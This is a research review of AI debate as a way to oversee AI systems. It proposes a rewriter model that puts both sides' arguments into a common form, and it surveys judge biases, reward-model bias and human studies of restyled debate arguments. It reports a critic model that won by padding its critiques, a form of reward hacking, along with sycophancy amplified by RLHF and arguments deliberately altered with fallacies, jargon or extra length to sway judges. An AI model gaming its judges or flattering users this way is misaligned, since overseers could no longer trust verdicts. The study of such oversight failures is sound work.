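# Evaluator biases of language models in the rewriting of arguments for human judges

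## Argument rewriting in debate and the four evaluator biases

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two language models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a human judge reads the exchange and decides which answer is right. The verdict can then be used to reward the winning model in training, which makes whatever it did to win more likely next time. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues explain the reasoning behind it in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). A person may be unable to tell whether a very capable system's answer is correct, but a second system of equal ability can point out the flaws, and it is easier for the person to decide whether the objection holds. One of the conditions Buhl and colleagues list for debate to produce honest models is good human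 input, meaning that the judges reward correct answers reliably enough over the questions that reach them.

The judge can also be a model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one Google DeepMind model in two roles, a solver of mathematics problems and a critic of the solutions. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. This kept the judge's verdicts accurate for longer than training without a critic did. In early runs without a word limit, however, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long text. Training can therefore reinforce anything that sways the judge, not only the content of the argument. Limiting each critique to 150 words removed the length problem,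 but it also cut short some explanations that might have helped the judge.

Human judges also make many mistakes. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 participants on little-known scientific and technical topics, and arranged for about half of the judges to start from a mistaken general belief. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but more than four in ten verdicts were still wrong.

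How much harm such errors do depends on their pattern. Two people may read the same debate and disagree, or one person may decide differently on another day. Random errors like these make training slower and more expensive, but they average out over many verdicts. Errors that always lean the same way do not. If judges tend to side with the more fluent or confident speaker, training on their verdicts makes the models more fluent and confident, whichever answer is true. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) moved human verdicts by 8.6 percentage points by changing how one side argued.

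The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) named systematic human error as a weak point of debate in a May 2025 post, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a page of its research agenda, lists possible causes, including limited attention, prior beliefs, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. On that page, the institute asks how to design an evaluation process that keeps such errors small. Its narrower questions are whether to give confident raters more weight, whether to pool several people's judgments, whether raters should discuss a case before rating it, and how much time they should have.

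Two other items on the page are relevant to how arguments are worded. People can sometimes tell whether an expert is trustworthy from the tone, confidence or crispness of a message, without sharing the expertise, and the institute asks whether similar signals exist for AI models. It also wants experiments with human subjects on stability, meaning whether small changes in the input to an oversight procedure greatly change the outcome. The agenda does not propose rewriting arguments for debate judges, but it mentions paraphrasers once, as a way to keep sensitive information from human auditors.

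### Rewriting arguments into a common form

Argument standardisation means rewriting all the arguments in a debate into a common form, so that judges respond to content rather than style. A language model, here called the rewriter, restates each argument in the same register and layout and at a similar length. The person or system that asks for the rewriting is called the requester.

> **Before:** Come on, anyone who has pushed a pram across Mill Street KNOWS the cars have to go!! The next town closed its high street and shop takings went up 12%. What more do you want?

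> **After:** The town should close Mill Street to cars. Crossing the street on foot is difficult, especially with a pram. When a neighbouring town closed its high street, shop takings rose by 12 per cent.

The rewrite keeps the claim, the observation and the figure, but drops the shouting and the appeal to what everybody knows. If the opposing argument began as a dry paragraph from a transport department, the two would now look much alike, and a judge who dislikes either original style would have less to react to. Judges with different tastes in prose should then disagree less often, and a debater should gain less from rhetoric. But even this short rewrite involved choices. "Has to go" became "should close", which is milder. "When" keeps the hint that the closure caused the rise in takings, which "in the same year that" would have weakened.

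Parts of the idea are already in use. Carro and colleagues limited their debaters to 100 words per turn, which standardises length. For model judges, Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, recommends putting all answers into the same format before comparing them, or telling the judge to disregard format. He recommends this because four of the five models he tested strongly preferred an answer with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, to the same content in plain prose. Two human annotators who read a sample of the same pairs chose the formatted version only 57% of the time.

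Rewriting whole arguments is also technically routine. In *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback*, Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues (2024) built a rewriter for online discussions so that moderators would not have to delete abusive posts. They began with an instruction-following version of LLaMA, a small open model from 2023. Given only a prompt, it produced rewrites that readers scored about as high as those of hired human writers on a combined measure of appropriateness, faithfulness and fluency (3.57 against 3.63 out of 5).

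They then trained the model further with a reward made of two parts:

reward = α × similarity to the original + (1 − α) × appropriateness

Automatic classifiers supplied both scores, and the weight α set the balance between them. Readers ranked rewrites by five versions of the model and by human writers from first to sixth. The version trained for appropriateness alone ranked best, averaging 1.89, although readers gave it only 2.65 out of 5 for preserving the meaning. The most faithful version scored 4.75 for meaning but ranked last, averaging 5.15. This trade-off may be acceptable for content moderation, but it would be a bad one in a debate, because a judge should not receive a rewrite that has drifted from the original, even if readers like it.

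In rare cases, the best-liked version reversed an argument's stance, for instance by changing "not" to "is", or neutralised it by adding counterarguments and concluding that both views deserve consideration. Short arguments were the most prone to this. The paper's example, from an online dispute about abortion, shows a milder change in meaning. The rewriter removed the capital letters and an insult, but also added a closing thought about living with physical scars.

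### Four biases of models that judge text

A rewriter is a language model, and language models show several known biases when they serve as judges. Much of the research goes back to a 2023 study in which Lianmin Zheng and colleagues used MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions, to compare GPT-4's verdicts with human preferences. They found good agreement overall, but also biases towards longer answers and answers in certain positions. The measurements below come from 2026. Almost all concern summaries or answers to questions, and none concerns the two sides of a debate.

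**Position bias** is a preference for a text because of its place in the input. Researchers measure it by showing a model judge the same two texts in both orders and counting how often each position wins. An unbiased judge picks the first position half the time, so the size of the bias is |P(first wins) − 0.5|. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, computed this for 21 model judges on MT-Bench answers. The values ran from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model for which one position won about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model in the same family as the least biased judge, reached 0.125, so a model's family does not reliably predict its position bias.

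The direction of the order bias varies too. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, repeated each of 29 comparisons 50 times with two small OpenAI models. GPT-4o-mini chose the first answer in most runs on 72% of the questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 59%, which chance could explain. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to choose the second answer when comparing summaries. *BayesJudge* (2026) counted 908 pairs on which that model's verdict depended on the order or was otherwise inconsistent. The model chose whichever summary came second in both orders on 794 of these pairs, and whichever came first on only one. On the MT-Bench answers of Norman and colleagues, the same model had a bias of only 0.041, so the bias depends on the task as well as the model.

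Repeating a judgment reduces random variation but does not remove bias. In Yagubyan's study, the verdict departed from the judge's own majority in 13.6% of identical trials, and on average 11 trials were enough for a vote that matched the 50-trial result 95% of the time. But Qwen 3 8B, which was among the most repeatable judges that Norman and colleagues tested, also had the strongest position bias. Similarly, in argument standardisation, a rewriter that always weakened one side could make human judges agree with each other more and be wrong more often.

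**Verbosity bias** is a preference for a longer text when the extra length adds nothing. The measured result depends on the method. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between two answers with the verdict and found almost no correlation. It was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Soumik instead built 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long and with no new facts. His score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so zero means no preference. For the five models that appear in both studies, the table gives position bias and length correlation on MT-Bench, and the score on the padded pairs.

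| Model judge | Position bias | Length correlation | Padding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 0.0011 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | 0.0025 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.0009 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.045 | 0.0031 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.008 | 0.0035 | −0.12 |

The Llama and Gemini models preferred padding, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter text. When the longer answer was more complete, all five chose it with an accuracy of 88% or more. The two sets of results can both be right, because in ordinary benchmark pairs the longer answer also differs in content and accuracy, which can hide a preference for padding. The padded pairs isolate that preference, and they are closer to a rewriting step, where the content should stay the same while the length may change. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all the padding, and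 padding by people might have a different effect. The models tested are also older, so the table does not show which way current ones lean.

**Self-preference** is a model's preference for text that it wrote or that resembles its own writing. It is hard to measure because a model may rank its own answer first when that answer is the best. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. Eight models answered 620 clinical questions from practising physicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers with authorship hidden. The bias is the average rank an answer received from the seven other models minus the rank it received from its own author. If the others rank an answer fourth on average and its author ranks it second, the bias is +2.

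The bias averaged +1.22 places across all judges, out of a possible seven, and ranged from +0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to +2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Showing the judges the authors' names lowered it slightly, which suggests that they respond to style or habits of reasoning rather than to names. This matters for rewriting because a rewriter also sees arguments without knowing who wrote them.

Researchers still dispute how much of this is true self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) defines self-preference as how much more likely a judge is to favour its own inferior answer than a similarly inferior answer by another model. This stricter test excludes mistakes that any judge might make on a hard question. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports raw scores for ten judges. Three rated their own texts significantly higher than other models'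 texts, and two rated their own significantly lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared when the comparison controlled for other differences.

**Sycophancy** means favouring what the user appears to believe or want, whatever its merits. Unlike the other three biases, which arise from the texts or their order, it arises from the user. Suppose the prompt shows that the user wants Mill Street closed, and a model judge rates the case for closing it as stronger. The judge is sycophantic if it would have rated the opposing case as stronger for a user who wanted the street kept open. In a rewriting step, the requester takes the place of the user.

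Sycophancy also appears in the answers that models write. The other three biases are defined and measured by how a judge ranks two or more finished texts. A rewriter produces a new version of an argument, and a human judge then does the choosing. Does a model that prefers long, familiar or first-placed text as a judge also strengthen one side when it rewrites arguments?

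## How a bias in judging could reach a rewritten argument

To see whether a rewriter favours one side, one needs a measure of what rewriting does to a debate. Let s(x) be the persuasive strength of a text x for a human judge. If a and b are the arguments of sides A and B, then

P(A wins) = σ(s(a) − s(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The logistic function σ turns any difference in strength into a probability. Equal strengths give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73% and a lead of 2 about 88%. Adding the same amount to both strengths does not change the probability. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. AI developers use it to turn people's choices between answers into scores for training. The model simplifies by giving each argument a single strength, although a rebuttal may work well against one opponent and be useless against another.

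### Tilt and bias

Write a′ and b′ for the rewritten arguments. The tilt is the change in A's strength minus the change in B's:

tilt = [s(a′) − s(a)] − [s(b′) − s(b)]

Suppose a debate starts even, and rewriting adds 0.5 to A's strength and 0.2 to B's. The tilt is 0.3, and A's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 57%. If both sides gain 0.5, the tilt is zero and A's chance stays at 50%, even though both texts now read better. Tilt matters most in close debates. If A already had a 90% chance of winning, a tilt of 0.3 would raise it to only about 92%.

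A tilt can be desirable, because standardisation is meant to change the relative strength of the sides whenever one of them had the better style. Suppose that the shouting in the appeal to close Mill Street lowers its strength by 0.4, so that it wins only 40% of the time against a sober argument of equal substance. A good rewrite brings it back to 50%, which is a tilt of 0.4.

Bias is the part of the tilt that depends on an irrelevant fact while the content stays fixed. Such facts include which text came first in the input, who wrote each text, and which side the requester supports. Suppose that the tilt towards the Mill Street appeal is 0.5 when the appeal comes first in the prompt and 0.3 when it comes second. The arguments are the same in both runs, so order accounts for the difference:

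bias from order = tilt(A first) − tilt(B first) = 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2

A swap test makes this comparison by running the rewriter twice, with one such fact changed between runs. The test does not catch every harmful bias. A rewriter that weakened all arguments from personal experience would do so in both runs, so the measured difference would be zero.

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines bias in model judges in much the same way. A judge is biased if it gives systematically different scores to two inputs that differ only in surface features that don't affect meaning. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* provides a clear example. Ten models scored sets of story constraints that were matched for quality. They gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own choice and lower scores to sets labelled as another's, regardless of who had chosen them.

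A model's bias in judging can affect an argument it rewrites only if something causes the bias to influence its writing. Training may have rewarded the same features in the model's writing and in its judging. The model may also have to judge a text to decide what to change, or it may give unequal attention to two texts in the same input.

### Training that rewards the same features

Developers train most language models partly on preferences. People, or another model, compare pairs of answers, and the developers fit a reward model to these choices. The reward model scores any answer, and further training adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the reward model overvalues a feature, the language model may learn to write with more of it and to favour it when judging.

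Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a trait spreads in this way. Let g be 1 for an answer that has the trait and 0 for one that does not, let r be the answer's reward, and let β be the strength of the training. When training is weak,

change in the share of answers with the trait ≈ β × Cov(g, r)

The covariance is over the answers the model would have written before this training. A trait therefore spreads if answers with it tend to score higher, even if nobody meant to reward it. Suppose half of a model's rewrites sound confident, and these score 0.2 higher on average than the rest. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05, so with β = 1 the share of confident rewrites rises from 50% to about 55%.

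To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. On 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. The researchers then sampled several replies per prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Larger samples led to more agreement with the user's mistake on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher, and to less on the others.

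Reward models have other biases. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five models, including the one that led a standard ranking at the time.

| Feature | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Correct solutions to school mathematics problems, of about 170 or 480 words, against wrong ones | An older model favoured the long version; several newer ones penalised it, and sometimes chose a short wrong solution instead |
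| Hedging | Correct answers with and without an opening such as "I'm not entirely sure" | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer carried the hedge |
| Agreement with the user | Questions that the reward model could answer, with a wrong answer suggested by the user | The reward models sided with the user in 24% to 63% of cases |
| Position | The correct answer at different places in a list | Results deviated by 2% to 28% across positions |
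| Model style | Reward compared with how typical a text is of each of ten language models | The correlation averaged about 0.1 in size, and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models |

All of these features except hedging match the known biases of model judges. The developers of the newer models had chosen their training data to remove a preference for long answers, and the length result also shows that such a correction can overshoot.

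Fein and colleagues did not study how far language models pick up these biases in training. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with one of the same five reward models. That reward model penalises hedging, but ordinary training did not change the language model's expressed confidence. When the researchers added a penalty for length, answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words) on average, but expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and accuracy on open factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. So a bias in the reward does not always appear in the writing, and suppressing one bias can bring out another. A developer who trains a model to keep rewritten arguments short could likewise make them sound more certain.

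The most direct evidence that biased preferences change a model's output comes from an experiment that introduced the bias deliberately. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had models recommend one of two occupations to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. They flipped a growing share of the preference labels towards the stereotype. With ordinary reward models, the trained models' recommendations became more stereotyped as that share grew. So did their film recommendations, although films were not part of the training. When the reward was instead a weighted sum of scores on explicit criteria, much less of the bias appeared in the recommendations.

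Gaebler and colleagues also found a bias that nobody had planted. They asked three models to rank answers under a written constitution that discourages sycophancy. Gemma 3 12B still favored sycophantic answers, Qwen3 14B was about neutral, and GPT-OSS 20B ranked them lower. After training with a penalty for sycophancy, all three models gave ratings that depended less on whether the user claimed to like or dislike a text. This held even for arguments, although the training texts were only poems and mathematical solutions. The effect of training on one kind of text can therefore carry over to another. But the models in these experiments produced recommendations and ratings, not rewritten arguments.

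### Deciding what to fix

A model instructed to put an argument into plain, neutral prose has to choose which sentences to change, so it judges the text even if it never states a judgement. If it treats the Mill Street appeal as a worse text than the transport department's paragraph, it may change more of the appeal. The extra edits could help the appeal by repairing its faults, or hurt it by removing a detail that would have persuaded the human judge.

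Some evidence suggests that models edit text towards the qualities of their own writing. In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 revised 45 pairs of scientific abstracts. Their edits mainly improved the qualities in which AI-written abstracts were already strong, and improved individual sentences more than the text as a whole.

Models also change more than a task requires. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) reports on models repairing computer programs for which the smallest sufficient fix was known. GPT-5.5 High repaired 82% of the programs at the first attempt, but made more than four times as many unnecessary changes as Claude Opus 4.7. A test can show whether an edited program still works, but arguments have no such check. *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (Ziegenbein,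 Stahl and Wachsmuth, 2026) reports that models tend to scatter edits through an argument and change its meaning, while human editors make self-contained changes that preserve the meaning.

Evidence from translation makes it less likely, at least for that task, that models revise a text by diagnosing it word by word and then repairing it. *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026) examined which words models changed when they revised a draft translation. If they were looking for weak spots, they should have changed the words that the model that wrote the draft had been least confident about. Across seven language pairs, that confidence predicted the edits hardly better than chance. A model could still edit one whole text more heavily than another, and low confidence in a word is not the same as a low opinion of the passage.

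### Two texts in one input

Joint rewriting puts both arguments into one model call, so their order can affect the rewrites. The model might match the tone of the second argument to that of the first, or shorten the second to avoid repeating points it has already covered. Isolated rewriting prevents these order effects because each call contains only one argument.

Position bias in model judges is one reason to expect order effects in rewriting. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) found that GPT-4o's verdict changed with the order of the answers on 58.3% of comparisons from AlpacaEval, a set of varied user requests, and on 50.7% of those from the more technical Arena-Hard. Some of these pairs were probably so close in quality that a slight influence could change the verdict. A rewriter does not have to choose between the texts, so a small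 difference in attention might not affect its output. These figures are therefore a reason to measure order effects in rewriting, but they do not show how large those effects are.

### Why the transfer is not automatic

A model can behave quite differently when it writes and when it judges. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) introduces the No-Consensus benchmark to compare the two. The benchmark draws on ten datasets of questions on which people disagree, such as moral dilemmas, matters of taste and political controversies. Each question has two defensible answers. Where the source data included people's answers, the researchers generally kept a question only if no more than 70% of people had given the same answer.

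Five models were tested on the questions in several roles. As answerers, they could agree, disagree or call the matter debatable. As judges, they read a case of up to 100 words for each side, written by another copy of the same model, and either compared the two cases directly or scored each one separately. In another set-up, two copies debated for three rounds and a third judged the debate. A response counted as neutral if an answerer chose "debatable", or if a judge declared a tie or gave equal scores.

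The models were mostly neutral when they answered questions themselves. On controversial questions, they were neutral less often when they judged arguments than when they answered. The drop was 79 to 96 percentage points when they compared two cases side by side, 46 to 68 points when they scored the cases separately, and 35 to 75 points when they judged a debate. The choice of debaters had little effect on how often a judge called a tie. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so in 8–11% of debates, and Llama 3.1 8B in 62–65%.

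If a rewriter behaves more like an answerer than a judge, its judging biases may stay out of the text. But rewriting both cases together may be riskier, because the models were least neutral when they saw both at once. The size of the gap between answering and judging is uncertain, because GPT-4o often took a side even as an answerer when the prompt did not offer a neutral option. A judge may also have preferred a case because it was better argued, which is not a bias.

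Other research compares writing and judging within a single model. *RankAlign* (2025) describes a "generator–validator gap", in which a model produces answers it then fails to confirm as correct, or confirms answers it would not produce. The paper's training method narrowed this gap by 31.8% on average. Work on narrowing the gap continued with *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026), which proposes another method.

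Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, tested whether a model that answers a question correctly is also better at judging another model's answer to it. They used eleven judge models and controlled for whether the judged answer was right. The correlation between answering and judging well was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of model and dataset, and never exceeded 0.5. When each judge received its own answer as a reference, the correlation rose above 0.5 in 22 of the 33, so the link between the two tasks depends partly on the prompt. By analogy, a rewriter told to assess each argument before restating it might bring more of its judging biases into the text than one told only to restate.

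Comparisons between models show a closer link between writing and judging. Liu, Liu and Cohan ranked 15 models as writers and as judges, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard for both. After they excluded comparisons on which GPT-4o contradicted itself, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.84 on AlpacaEval and 0.97 on Arena-Hard. *UQ* (2025), which tests models on unsolved questions, reports an exception. Across model families, the stronger answerer is not always the stronger checker. The high correlations are compatible with Lin and colleagues' results because better models tend to do better at both tasks, even if success on a question is a poor predictor of judging an answer to that same question. All of these studies measure ability, and a model could write and judge equally well but still favour long text in only one of the two tasks.

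Finally, a bias that reaches the text affects the verdict only if human judges respond to it, and people do not always share models' preferences. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built pairs of answers in which one had more of a single feature: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. Three model judges chose the more sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. On average across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. Reward models came closest to people's preferences on list formatting. A rewriter that gave one side more of what models prefer could therefore leave the human verdict unchanged, or even lose that side votes.

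## How far presentation moves human judges

Liu and colleagues at Brown University provide the most direct evidence of how human judges react to changes in an argument's tone, length and emphasis. They restyled one side of a debate at a time and asked people to pick a winner. The study tested judging and involved no rewriter, but a rewriter would tilt a debate in the same way, by changing one side's wording while keeping most of the facts fixed.

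### The detective-story debates

The researchers based debates on four short detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one language model accuses the culprit and another accuses an innocent suspect. Each model speaks three times, first to lay out the facts, then to accuse, then to rebut. The judge reads only the debate, not the story. In *The Diamond Necklace*, a necklace vanishes from a bedroom during a cocktail party. One side accuses Fiona Duncan, whose pointed heels leave dents in carpets, and the other accuses Colonel Barrow, whose baggy suit has large pockets.

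Each story had one plain debate and 16 altered ones, because the researchers applied four manipulations to either side in two versions each:

4 stories × (1 + 4 manipulations × 2 sides × 2 versions) = 68 debates

To alter a debate, the researchers had a model write a new accusation and rebuttal for one side and left all the other turns unchanged. They recruited 400 participants through Prolific. Each participant judged one debate and earned a 50-cent bonus for picking the side that accused the culprit. The researchers excluded 31 people, nearly all for reading implausibly fast. Of the remaining 369, 72 had read a plain debate and 297 an altered one.

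### The shift towards the altered side

The main analysis was a logistic regression:

log-odds of choosing side A = α + βX

Here X is +1 if side A has the altered text, −1 if side B has it, and 0 in a plain debate. A positive β means judges moved towards the altered side. The estimates were α = 0.448 and β = 0.366. The Bradley–Terry model also measures persuasive strength in log-odds, so β can be read as an average tilt of about 0.37. In an evenly balanced debate, this tilt would raise the altered side's chance of winning from 50% to 59%.

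Liu and colleagues converted the result to percentage points by taking half the difference between the two altered conditions:

Δ = ½ [σ(α + β) − σ(α − β)] = ½ (69.3% − 52.0%) ≈ 8.6 points

The 95% interval runs from 2.9 to 14.2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the whole shift (p = .002).

The regression assumes that altering the text has an equally large effect for either side, but the raw percentages are less even. Judges chose side A in 70.8% of the plain debates, where the fitted model predicts 61.0%. They chose it 66.9% of the time when side A had the altered text and 49.7% of the time when side B had it. Altering side B therefore lowered side A's share by about 21 points, while altering side A did not raise it. With only 72 judges, the plain figure is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the imbalance may be noise. The 17-point gap between altering side A and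 altering side B is a firmer result.

The separate estimates are much less certain, because each rests on only 72 to 76 judges of altered debates.

| Manipulation | What it did to the text | Shift (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept returning to one opening fact as the standard for weighing the rest | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Used one of seven kinds of faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
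| Jargon | Described ordinary facts in legal or forensic-sounding terms | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Added a second reason, with its own facts and explanation | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

All four effects are in the same direction, but none is statistically significant alone. A test found no significant difference between them (p = .956), so there is no basis for ranking verbosity as the most effective.

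The verbosity result also needs careful interpretation because the longer text contained an extra reason as well as extra words. In one debate where the colonel's accuser had the verbose version, a judge sided against the colonel, explaining that his large pockets gave him a better opportunity than the dents in the carpet suggested Fiona had. The researchers' notes for that story list the pockets as the additional reason against him, so this judge was probably responding to the extra fact as well as the extra length. People may like longer texts in general, but this experiment does not separate that preference from the effect of the added reason.

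### How the researchers chose the debates

Six model judges gave verdicts on each altered debate before any person read it. Liu and colleagues compared these with the same models' verdicts on the plain version, and kept the altered debate only if at least one verdict shifted towards the altered side and none shifted away. Otherwise they generated a new version and repeated the test.

Across the 64 altered debates that passed, 97 of the 384 model verdicts changed (about 25%). Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict in 4 debates and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 24. Comparing the 25% with the human shift of 8.6 points does not show that models are easier to sway, because the selection rule guaranteed at least one changed verdict per debate, or 17%. The researchers preregistered a comparison between people and models but left it out of their analysis.

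The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that when a change of presentation sways some model judges, it tends to sway people too. This matters because people and models do not always like the same features, as Bharadwaj and colleagues found for flattery and jargon. But the selection removed every alteration that had no effect on the models or backfired with any of them, and an ordinary rewriter would produce some of both, so the experiment does not estimate how often rewriting creates a persuasive advantage.

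The alterations were also deliberate, since the prompt instructed the writing model to win and defined the weakness to exploit, with examples. A rewriter in argument standardisation has the opposite instruction and rewrites both arguments. If it added the same amount of jargon to each, much of the effect might cancel out.

These debates were hard to judge. People picked the culprit's side just over 51% of the time, with or without a manipulation, which is barely better than chance. The same manipulations would probably change fewer verdicts where the evidence clearly favoured one side.

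### Speaking order

Speaking order, which the researchers had not set out to manipulate, was associated with a larger difference. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the plain debates, the figures were 75% and 32%. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage for the first speaker, similar to the position bias of model judges.

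The difference in accuracy may come at least partly from the stories rather than the speaking order, which was fixed for each story. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so comparing the orders also means comparing two pairs of stories. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the first pair and 51% and 29% in the second. If the second pair was harder, that would explain some or all of the difference.

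The model verdicts are weak evidence against this explanation. On the plain debates, the six models were right in 5 of 12 verdicts when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and in 8 of 12 when it spoke second, so the second pair was no harder for them. But four debates are too few to settle the question, and people may find different stories hard. Showing each story in both orders would have separated the two explanations.

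*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used a design of that kind. Each debater argued both positions and opened at least once, and the second speaker had a persistent advantage, whichever models were debating. In their later experiments, Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by having both debaters write each round at the same time, and they prepared every debate in both orders. Similarly, display order can bias a judge even when the rewriting is fair, so it needs balancing separately.

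### Whether judges notice

Biased presentation would do less harm if judges could recognise it and allow for it. After the verdict, Liu and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed any biased style or reasoning. Of those who had read an altered debate, 55% said they had, compared with 49% of those who had read a plain one. Only 30% correctly named the altered side, and 11% identified the type of manipulation. Participants recognised verbosity most often, with 21% naming both the side and the type.

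The 88 judges who correctly identified the altered side had chosen it less often than the others, 48% against 63% (p = .014). This may mean that noticing a manipulation weakens it. However, judges answered the question after giving their verdict, and some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected its case. These judges were also no better at reaching the right verdict, at 52% compared with 51% for the rest. The manipulation was on the culprit's side in half the altered debates, so distrusting the altered side was as likely to lead a judge to the wrong verdict as to the right one.

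People familiar with the manipulation they encountered followed it just as often as people who were not, and those with more experience judging or taking part in debates did not consistently resist it better. Judges who based their verdict on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons, but they had mostly read the two easier stories, and they still sided with the altered text in 69% of altered debates.

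It would therefore be unwise to rely on judges to report a rewrite that favors one side. They would have less evidence of bias than the participants at Brown, who could compare a restyled side with a plain one. Their complaints would also be hard to interpret when half the readers of an unaltered debate report bias.

More time for checking may not solve the problem. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 difficult questions on law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. The participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question and knew its answers were usually but not always correct. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. On average, their confidence in the model's answer rose even when the answer was wrong, although by less than when it was right. Many said they had found nothing to contradict it.

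For each question, half the participants also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 74% for the others and 75% for GPT-4 alone. Domain experts judged that only 39% of the suggested points on the wrongly answered questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The experiment suggests that a judge who already expects one side to be right may read further material as support for it. However, these participants were checking a single answer, whereas a debate includes an opponent who looks for flaws.

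### Confidence as a warning sign

If confident verdicts are more reliable, a debate procedure can discard hesitant ones or give them less weight. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, keeping only verdicts with a stated confidence of at least 75 out of 100 raised accuracy from 61.3% to 74.0%. Voting weighted by confidence produced the most accurate group decisions, at 65.3%, but simple voting was close behind at 62.5%.

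In the Brown study, by contrast, judges who rated their confidence 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale were right less than half the time. In altered debates, each extra point of confidence was associated with 19% higher odds of having chosen the altered side, although the interval for this estimate starts at zero. The two studies differ in subject and format, so manipulation may not explain the difference. Even so, a persuasive style could raise judges' confidence as well as win votes, and weighting votes by confidence would then increase the effect of style on the result.

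### Human and model judges compared

An early large comparison gives reasons for caution about using model judges, which are cheaper than people, in place of human readers when checking a rewriter. The comparison, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Debaters could quote the text, and a tool marked which quotations were genuine.

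| Help given to the judge | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One model arguing for an assigned answer, right half the time | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The best model judge at the time was GPT-4-Turbo, which is now outdated. The human judges were unusually good, since the researchers trained 30 recruits and kept the 21 who agreed best with one another and gave the best explanations. Training, verified quotations and a different task may help explain why these judges did so much better than the participants at Brown.

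Human judges tended to be less confident than their accuracy warranted, while GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident. It sometimes reversed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, yet remained more than 98% confident. Khan and colleagues describe this position bias in humans inconsistently, calling it minimal compared with the models' in one place and similar to GPT-4-Turbo's in another.

GPT-4-Turbo also favoured longer arguments when the researchers asked debaters for 100, 200 or 300 words. They therefore capped arguments at 150 words in the main experiments, so they did not measure whether their human judges had the same preference.

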